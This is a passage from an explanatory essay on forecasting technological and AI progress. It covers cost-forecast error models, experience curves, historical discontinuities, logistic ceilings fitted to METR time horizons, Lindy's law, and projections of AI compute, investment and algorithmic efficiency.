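The value of 0.63 is somewhat suspect. Farmer and Lafond chose it because it made the predicted errors as large as the observed ones, but direct estimates from the individual records average only about 0.25. They point out that θ is hard to measure in short records. However, trends that change slope would also enlarge the errors and inflate a θ fitted to them, and Farmer and Lafond could not tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, a single value matched the errors at 20 different forecast horizons, which was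 not guaranteed. A forecaster can use it as an empirical correction that makes the error band about as wide as past errors, whatever caused them.

Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to overestimate progress. This would happen if some of the curves were starting to flatten, but few of the records are long enough to show this.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and θ = 0.63. Their model gives a median price in 2030 of about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% range from 2 cents to a little over a dollar. They put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Without autocorrelation, the chance would have been about 1%.

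### From an error in cost to an error in date

Many forecasts, including most about AI, state when a quantity will reach some level. Dividing the error in the quantity's logarithm by the logarithm's yearly change gives a rough error in years.

Faster trends are also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They knew of no reason to expect this, and suggested that investors may be trading risk against return.

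A fast trend can have a much larger error in cost than a slow one and still give dates that are no less accurate. A technology that improves at a logarithmic rate of 0.1 a year has a typical K of about 0.10. If its record has six yearly changes and we ignore autocorrelation, the standard error ten years ahead is a factor of 1.6 in cost, or about five years in time. A technology that improves at 0.5 a year, so that its cost halves about every 17 months, has a typical K of 0.40. With a record of the same length, its standard error is a factor of eight in cost but only about four years in time. With autocorrelation, both date errors grow to between five and seven years. A forecaster who extends a record this short to 2036 should allow for an error of that size even if the trend continues and everyone agrees on the level it has to reach.

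### Moore's law or Wright's law?

Under Moore's law, costs fall with the calendar, whatever anyone does. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who had studied aeroplane manufacture, proposed that they fall with experience. Under Wright's law, cost drops by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. In logarithms this is

y = y₀ + ωx,

where x is the logarithm of cumulative production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that ω is −0.38 for solar modules. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, each doubling cuts the cost by 23%.

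Nagy and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies, again by using earlier data to predict later data that were already known. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short range. A law that combined time with experience fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. The choice among the remaining laws made little difference, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

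Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's technologies using actual future production, which no real forecaster would know. Even with this advantage, it only slightly outperformed Moore's law.

The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and the cost changes at a steady rate μ, both laws fit, with ω = μ/r. For solar modules, the measured values are μ = −0.121 and r = 0.318, which give a ratio of −0.38, the same as the direct estimate of ω. When both rates are steady, the record cannot be used to tell whether time or experience brought the cost down. Steady growth in production also reduces the error formula for Wright's law to K²(τ + τ²/m).

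Production is often erratic, but cumulative production is smoother. Suppose output grows by 10% a year and cumulative production equals ten years of current output. Doubling output for one year leaves cumulative production only 9% higher than it would have been. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, the cost ends up just 3% lower. When output grows by 10% a year, cumulative production is only about a fifth as volatile as production, according to an approximation by Lafond and colleagues.

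The two laws give different forecasts when investment suddenly changes. If growth in cumulative production of solar modules slowed from 32% to 10% a year, a forecaster using Moore's law would still expect the price to fall to 30% of its starting level in ten years, while one using Wright's law would expect it to fall only to 68%. The difference matters just as much to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, because under Moore's law the subsidy would not affect the cost.

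Ordinary records can't show which law identifies the cause correctly, partly because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War, when demand came mostly from the war rather than from falling prices. According to a seminar announcement from INET Oxford, the economics institute where Lafond and Farmer worked, output also rose and then fell, so production didn't increase steadily with time as it usually does. The study attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to progress that came with time. If the same held for solar modules, the price in the slowdown example would fall to about 45%. A forecaster projecting a trend that has depended on rapidly growing investment should therefore say how the forecast would change if investment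 levelled off.

### Sudden jumps

A random walk with normally distributed shocks makes very large jumps practically impossible. Farmer and Lafond found little sign in their errors that extreme shocks were more common than a normal distribution implies, but they looked only at unit costs. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised in 2020), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, covers a wider range of measures, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

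AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, or jump in a trend, by how many years earlier it came than the trend predicted. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later reached 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. A discontinuity of between 10 and 100 years is "moderate", and one of at least 100 years is "large". It is "robust" if the researchers judge that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly lies outside it.

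| Discontinuities | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| All of 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Twelve of 38 trends is 32%, which AI Impacts treats as a loose upper bound because it had gone looking for jumps. Its contributors started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have changed abruptly, according to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A separate count in *A prior for technological discontinuities* found 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of them as large and robust, or 4 in 50, and thought even that might be too high.

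*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

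Several of these jumps came from steady progress that had not yet counted towards the record. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. By 1919 they could, and they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of gradual gains in speed entered the record at once. The intercontinental missile caused a similar jump, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at thousands of knots to cross the ocean at all. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds separately could have predicted that jump.

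The choice of curve matters too. If ships had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along that curve, and by many measures nobody built one bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

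Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the height of a building. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 such trends, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons, one of Yudkowsky's examples of abrupt progress, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. Farmer and Lafond may have seen so few extreme shocks because a whole industry's costs seldom fall as abruptly as a single feature can jump, for example when an engineer builds one enormous ship at a loss.

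AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in either of its two AI trends. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which supports Christiano's use of chess as an example of gradual progress. The other was the error rate in an annual image-recognition contest, which had only two earlier years for comparison. Measuring discontinuities in years of progress also makes fast trends look smooth. A century of progress is a sevenfold increase for a quantity that grows by 2% a year, while ten years of progress is a thousandfold increase for one that doubles every year. A hundredfold jump overnight in the fast-growing quantity would therefore equal less than ten years of progress and would not count even as a moderate discontinuity.

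A jump can also be the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should refit the slope as well as move the starting point.

### Known products and new abilities

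Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of things that people already knew how to make, mostly up to 20 years ahead. Their results changed little when they tried forecasts of up to 73 years, but they had hardly any data to test at that distance, since every forecast more than 34 years ahead is about American milk. Over very long spans, computers have improved faster than exponentially, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

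The method also needs a unit that stays the same. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy today as it was in 1960, but television sets have changed, and Farmer and Lafond accept that changes in quality add error to their data. For AI, this is a version of Karnofsky's problem with the vertical axis. A forecaster can apply the error formula to any series of numbers, but nobody has tested it on 53 measures of machine ability, so its record with chemicals and transistors supports its use for AI only indirectly.

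An error band also cannot include an outcome of a different kind from those in the record. Grace recounts that before the first transatlantic cable in 1858, a message from New York took more than a week to reach London because it had to travel by ship. With a good record of crossing times, a forecaster in 1850 could have stated a sensible range for the speed of ships ten years later, but could not have foreseen a telegraph from those figures.

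## Judging when growth will slow

If a bacterium and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. They never do, because the colony runs out of food or reaches the side of the dish. Everything else that grows also needs space, energy or material, so its growth must end too. But knowing that growth must end doesn't give a useful date for when it will. A biologist who knows only that the colony can't outweigh the planet can rule out a third day of growth, but can't tell whether it will stop after five hours or fifteen.

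*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with the same petri dish example and concludes that AI will slow down soon. It lists five limits: computing power, algorithms, training data, the time it takes to test ideas in the real world, and the world's unpredictability. The essay argues that any one of these would be enough to slow AI down, and that anyone who expects exponential growth is therefore claiming there will be no limit.

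That overstates what a forecaster has to claim. Someone who predicts superintelligence needs to claim only that growth will last until AI gets there, whatever limits come later. The author recognizes that the question is when growth will slow, and places the limits at about human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". A commenter also expected an S-curve but disagreed about superintelligence. He or she thought the curve would level off far above human level, partly because human brains are limited by neurons that fire no more than about 100 times a second and by having to fit through the birth canal.

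### How little an early record reveals

Data on past growth seldom settle such a disagreement, and the equation behind the logistic curve shows why:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

K is again the ceiling. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, r(1 − x/K), which starts near r and falls to zero as x approaches K. The table shows the share of the initial rate that remains under two ceilings.

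| Value of x | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 250 | 75% | 97.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 95% |
| 900 | 10% | 91% |

Suppose r is 10% a year. At x = 50, growth is 9.5% a year under the lower ceiling and 9.95% under the higher one, although the second curve will end up ten times as high as the first. Detecting that difference of 0.45 percentage points would take very precise data. Even the long record of solar module prices, with 33 yearly changes and a volatility of 0.15, leaves a standard error of 2.6 points in the slope. The curves' levels are also too close to tell apart with almost any real measurement. If both start at 1, the one with the higher ceiling has reached 52.3 when the other reaches 50.

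A logistic curve reaches its inflection point halfway to the ceiling. The yearly gain is largest there, and percentage growth has fallen to half its initial rate. At x = 50, the inflection point is about four initial doubling times away under the lower ceiling and nearly eight under the higher one.

The research nonprofit METR measures the time horizons of AI systems but does not fit logistic curves to them. One reason, given in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

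### A ceiling for AI time horizons

METR originally found that time horizons at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It dismissed the logistic curve, or sigmoid, because the fitted turning point was far in the future. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They estimated that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

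That date implies a low ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a log of such results on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released shortly before the turning point, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released shortly after. If the curve was halfway up at about those values, it would level off between three and four hours.

The result depended heavily on the choice of scale. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a ten-minute error counts as much for GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, as for GPT-5, with one of over two hours. The early models therefore hardly affect the curve, and the last few largely determine where it bends. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340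 for METR's exponential, but METR had not tried to minimise that error, and a sigmoid has one more adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that they judged their curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

Their other, more interesting model treats a system's ability as the product of two technologies, each with its own sigmoid. One is the base language model, which developers improved for years by adding data and computing power. The other is reasoning, meaning extra training to work through a problem in steps before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The fit put the turning point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, then four months away. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base models were flattening, and total ability kept rising as if on a single exponential. Ge and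 colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points keeps growing until the last one has turned, then levels off. So whether AI levels off depends on whether someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to people who know the technology.

The two models gave different forecasts for the next few months. The single sigmoid had growth already slowing, while the two-part model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

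The single sigmoid failed almost at once. Ge and colleagues did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its results on 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the paper appeared. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about five hours, already above the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' turning point. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Cotra, who works at METR, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the ceiling.

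The exact figures are too uncertain to rely on. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had very few long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original study's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. METR had also changed its set of tasks, so the new results are not strictly comparable with the ones behind the sigmoid. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, the results mostly stayed within the old error ranges, so the change of tasks does not explain the difference between three and a half hours and twelve.

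The exponential extrapolation was also too low. With a doubling time of seven months, five hours would have grown to a little over six in the two and a half months between the two Claude models. In January Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that guess was much too conservative.

By November 2026 there was evidence against the two-part model as well. METR tested systems on a new set of tasks that included much longer ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were weaker on work that required judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

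Growth can also slow on one measure while continuing on another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's internal figures to estimate that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The equivalent figure on METR's tasks was four hours by early 2026. He also finds that the task length in OpenAI's figures grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports from the company's own records that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. Both findings can be true because Naam measures the task length at which systems reach a fixed success rate, while OpenAI measures the success rate on tasks within a fixed range of lengths. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its growth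 will eventually slow however fast AI improves.

The way progress is measured can also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a system can cross that range without improving much. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, is much harder to cross. If growth slows above 30 minutes, the cause may therefore be the tasks rather than slower progress in AI. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's results.

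This doesn't show that the exponential is right. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results, including results that Ge and colleagues did not have, and finds that the curves fit about equally well. The exponential reaches a horizon of one working month in September 2028 and an accelerating curve reaches it in November 2027, while a saturating curve almost never does. Whenever a sigmoid fails, someone can draw another with its ceiling just above the newest point. Ge and colleagues deserve some credit for publishing turning points that other people could check. The conference version of their paper has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still present the paper as showing that existing forecasts are fragile.

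### Turns that did not come on time

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) ranks the Pennsylvania paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and official projections of solar power second. Each year the International Energy Agency projects how much new solar capacity the world will install, and a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compares successive projections with what happened. Edition after edition showed installations levelling off almost immediately, but they kept growing. The projections were too low partly because the agency's main scenario assumed governments would do little more than they had already announced, while in practice governments tend to renew subsidies and targets that are due to expire.

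The third example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to start easing at the latest data point, and birth rates repeatedly fell further than it projected. The decline has to ease eventually because a birth rate can't go below zero, so the projections had the right general shape but put the slowdown too early. Alexander thinks South Korea's decline may have eased in 2025, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling.

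These cases show that experts can make the same mistake for years, but they don't show how common it is, because Alexander collected them for being mistakes. Someone could also collect cases where people expected growth to continue and it slowed, such as predictions about supersonic airliners and ten-gigahertz processors. Farmer and Lafond's cost records are a fairer sample, and in them, forecasts that continued the trend tended to be too optimistic over the longest periods.

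### A trend made of several technologies

The airspeed record rose for 70 years and then stopped rising. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official record in 1906, at 41 kilometres an hour. By 1939 a German propeller aircraft had reached 755, and jets set the later records. In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 flew at 3,530 kilometres an hour, and no aircraft has broken that record since.

Alexander reads the curve as three or four generations of technology. Engineers improved each until it neared its limits and then replaced it with a better one. Ge and colleagues propose the same pattern for AI. In 1939, just before the jet engine, someone who had examined only propellers would have predicted a plateau. Even with the new engines, the record's growth slowed from about 9% a year up to 1939 to about 4% a year from then until 1976.

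Economics as well as physics stopped the record from rising. Alexander says that the last generation of engines, which he calls ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour and that nobody had enough economic reason to develop the next one. The label is loose, since the SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. His economic point is strengthened by the X-15, a rocket plane that was carried into the air by a bomber and had already flown at over 7,000 kilometres an hour in 1967. It did not qualify for the record, but it proved that people could fly twice as fast, and no customer wanted to do so routinely.

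### Lasting as long again

When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. An eruption within the hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be an astonishing coincidence if it was 100,000 years ago.

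The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a trend will last L years altogether, and a forecaster comes across it at a random moment in its life, when it is T years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is no more than T/(T + t). A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 falls below any given fraction with a probability equal to that fraction. So

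chance of lasting at least t more years = T/(T + t).

The geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago has a 10/70 chance of staying quiet for the next hour, so the chance of an eruption is 86%. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, the usual starting point of the "scaling era", which makes the trend seven years old.

| Further years | Chance that the trend is still going |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 78% |
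| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 25% |
| 63 | 10% |

The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, which is Alexander's 22%. He writes that the trend should last "on average" another seven years, but seven is the median. The mean is the sum of the chances of survival over all future times. Up to t years, that sum is 7·ln(1 + t/7), which grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. The middle 80% of outcomes is very wide, running from about nine months to 63 years.

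If a forecaster applied the rule on every day of any trend's life, the median would be too short during the first half and too long during the second, so the forecaster would be wrong in each direction equally often. Processor clock rates grew quickly from 1978 to 2004. In 1980 the rule would have given that growth an even chance of lasting past 1982, and in 2003, with one year left, an even chance of lasting past 2028. In 1976 it would have given the growth in airspeed an even chance of lasting past 2046.

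Another problem is that people ask about a trend when it has become famous or when its latest data points look odd, rather than at random moments, and the derivation doesn't cover those cases.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. If the faster growth is a new trend, T is about three years and the chance of its ending within two years rises from 22% to 40%. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 12.5%.

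The end of a trend is no easier to define. Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape", which can include speeding up. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, although the company redacted the most important evidence. If METR is right, the old trend there ended with a speedup. So the 22% chance that the trend in AI progress ends within two years includes speedups as well as slowdowns.

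The rule also assumes that age is evidence of durability. In the earlier example of 100 technologies, a trend that had lasted 40 years still had only an even chance of lasting ten more. Under Lindy's law, the chance would be 40/50, or 80%. The two differ because the risk was known in the example. To someone who doesn't know the risk, a long life suggests that it was low all along. If they treat every constant yearly risk as equally likely beforehand, their estimate is exactly T/(T + t).

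Alexander uses the rule to argue that anyone who says AI will stop short of some alarming level should either produce a model of what will stop it or accept the default. That is fair, but the same demand applies to people who are sure the trend will continue. If the alarming level is five years away, the trend has a 58% chance of lasting that long under the default.

### Using the cause instead

Alexander would rather have forecasters understand the process. For an epidemic, doctors can estimate how fast the infection spreads, how long people stay infectious and how many could catch it. The number who could catch it sets the ceiling, and even a rough estimate of that ceiling is very useful. If growth is logistic and still far below the ceiling, a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the predicted turning point by only 3.3 doubling times. When cases in a city of a million double every three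 days, the turning point comes just six days later if 800,000 people eventually fall ill than if 200,000 do. The city's population is therefore a better guide to the turning point than any curve fitted to the first hundred cases.

If AI time horizons double every four months, a tenfold error in estimating their ceiling would shift the predicted turning point by about 13 months. But nobody has derived a ceiling from the way AI systems work, even to within a factor of ten. According to Alexander, forecasters understand things like how to build data centres and what they cost, but not things like why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data.

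Training data also show how a real limit can mislead forecasters. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicted only small gains from the text that developers had not yet used, and doubted that AI could generate a substitute. It argued that programs could learn Go or chess by playing millions of simulated games, but that nobody can simulate the world. In coding and mathematics, however, a computer can check the results, as it can in Go, so developers could train systems by trial and error without new human text. This has driven much of the recent progress in both fields. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The limit may therefore still hold for work such as choosing a good research question.

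A forecaster who expects a scarce input to slow growth also has to ask what could replace it. Electricity, chips and money are easier to assess in this respect than ideas, because companies have to order and pay for data centres well before they can use them.

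## Projecting hardware, spending and computing power

Computing power is the easiest AI trend to project, because companies commit money to it well in advance and the largest have to publish what they spend. If effective compute grows ten-billion-fold in a decade, as Genewein and colleagues calculate, people will be able to run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are human beings.

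The three factors in that calculation contribute very unequally.

| Factor | Growth per year | Length of record | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | about 60 years | 58-fold |
| Investment | 2.5-fold | about 10 years | 9,500-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | about 10 years | 59,000-fold |

Hardware has by far the longest record but contributes the least to the projected growth. Multiplying the ten-year figures together gives an increase of about 32 billion times. Genewein and colleagues round the yearly rate down to tenfold, which gives 10 billion times over ten years, about two-thirds less.

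### Computing power per dollar

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range from 36% to 66%. This matches the 1.5-fold annual increase in the DeepMind calculation.

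The match depends on the dates. Until mid-2024 performance per dollar rose by 6% a year, and then it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Over ten years, the slower rate would improve it 1.8-fold and the faster one a thousandfold, so a forecaster needs to average over several generations of chips. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar also rose by 49% a year between those two chips.

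Some gains in computing power per dollar can happen only once. Epoch AI priced Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. If competition cut that margin, a dollar would buy more computing power without better engineering, but Nvidia couldn't keep cutting it for ten years.

Dennard scaling, by which smaller transistors allowed higher clock rates, also ended in about 2005. Chip designers have gained some speed since then by using less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, but after three more halvings each number would be a single bit. (Epoch AI's 49% figure excludes this gain because it is adjusted for precision.) Genewein and colleagues add that as AI models grow, chips can spend more time moving data than calculating.

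A forecast based on a long hardware record can still be far off if it assumes that the growth rate will rise. In 2005 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 operations per second in 2023. His own later data put the figure about a hundred times lower, according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay in the personal newsletter Letters from Prometheus. Overestimating each year's growth factor by 29% is enough to produce an error of that size over 18 years.

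### Investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). If that sum grew 2.5-fold every year, it would pass world economic output, now roughly $120 trillion, in less than six years. So investment cannot grow at this rate for the full decade, however useful AI turns out to be. Even if spending grew by 77% a year, the planned increase over 2025, it would pass world output in nine or ten years.

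If instead the world economy grows by 3% a year after inflation and these four companies' capital spending reaches 5% of world output in 2036, their spending would grow by about 27% a year. With the other two factors unchanged, effective compute would grow about 40-million-fold over the decade, less than a two-hundredth of the DeepMind figure. The 5% is arbitrary, but doubling it would raise annual spending growth only to 36%.

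Growth in spending on AI chips has already slowed. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's study of performance per dollar add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending therefore grew threefold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2025. Companies may also find further increases harder to pay for. According to a June 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Any spending above that cash has to come from savings, borrowing or outside investors.

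Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of current estimates updated in November 2026, also gives the number 2.5, but for the yearly growth since 2024 in the total computing power of AI chips sold. This figure already includes improvement in the chips, so multiplying it by a further 1.5 for better hardware would count that improvement twice. Dividing it by 1.49 to remove the hardware improvement leaves growth in spending of about 1.7-fold a year. Combined with threefold yearly progress in algorithms, the 2.5-fold growth in computing power would increase the world's effective compute 7.5-fold a year, or about 560-million-fold in ten years.

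This rate, too, depends on the period. Sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

Individual companies' use of computing power can grow faster than the world total for a while. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But if they started with a quarter of it and their use quadrupled each year while the total tripled, they would be using all of it in less than five years.

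### If investment stops growing

Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They expect today's AI abilities to become a cheap commodity even in this case, which they call "cognitive industrialization".

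This claim is more modest than a forecast of superintelligence because it requires no new abilities, but it still has exceptions. Newer AI systems may need much more computing power, and someone defending a bank against hackers can't settle for last year's system if the hackers have this year's.

The fourfold rate may depend on growing investment. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of computing power to find better algorithms. If investment levelled off and the yearly gains fell to 1.3-fold for hardware and 2-fold for algorithms, the $1 billion task would cost about $70,000 after ten years, about 70 times as much as in the DeepMind calculation.

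### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power it takes to reach a fixed result. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet set a record in an image-recognition contest, and later programs matched its score with far less computation. Genewein and colleagues describe this saving as "about twice the rate of Moore's law" and put it at threefold a year. But with Moore's law at 1.5-fold a year, twice the rate is 2.25-fold, because the gains multiply. Using 2.25 instead of 3 reduces the ten-year total to about 2 billion.

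For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

C = k·ln F + b,

where C is the score, F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much the score rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To reach the same score a year later, developers therefore needed less computation by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

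The estimate is fragile because k is in the denominator of an exponent and because each family contained only four models. If extra computation raises scores only a little, more of the progress must have come from better algorithms.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
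| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The full range runs from no improvement in algorithms to a 50-fold improvement a year. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also had to assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs, an assumption they had too little data to check.

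Falling prices are easier to observe than progress in algorithms, but they have several causes. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 5 to 10 times a year for leading models. Competition and better hardware caused part of that fall, so Genewein and colleagues use a smaller figure from the same research, about threefold a year, for algorithms alone. Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance chosen.

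### How the errors compound

Suppose the true yearly rate is between 1.3 and 1.7 for hardware, between 1.5 and 3.5 for investment and between 2 and 6 for algorithms. These ranges are only illustrative, and the one for algorithms is much narrower than the range Ho and colleagues found. Multiplying the three lowest rates and the three highest gives these results:

| Growth in effective compute | All rates low | DeepMind's rate | All rates high |
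|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | 3.9-fold | 10-fold | 36-fold |
| In three years | 59-fold | 1,000-fold | 45,000-fold |
| In ten years | 10^5.9 | 10^10 | 10^15.5 |
| Years to a thousandfold increase | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

An error in a growth rate accumulates every year, as an error in the slope does in Farmer and Lafond's formula. After ten years, the highest and lowest projections of effective compute differ by a factor of more than a billion. Estimates of when effective compute will have grown a thousandfold differ much less, ranging from two to five years.

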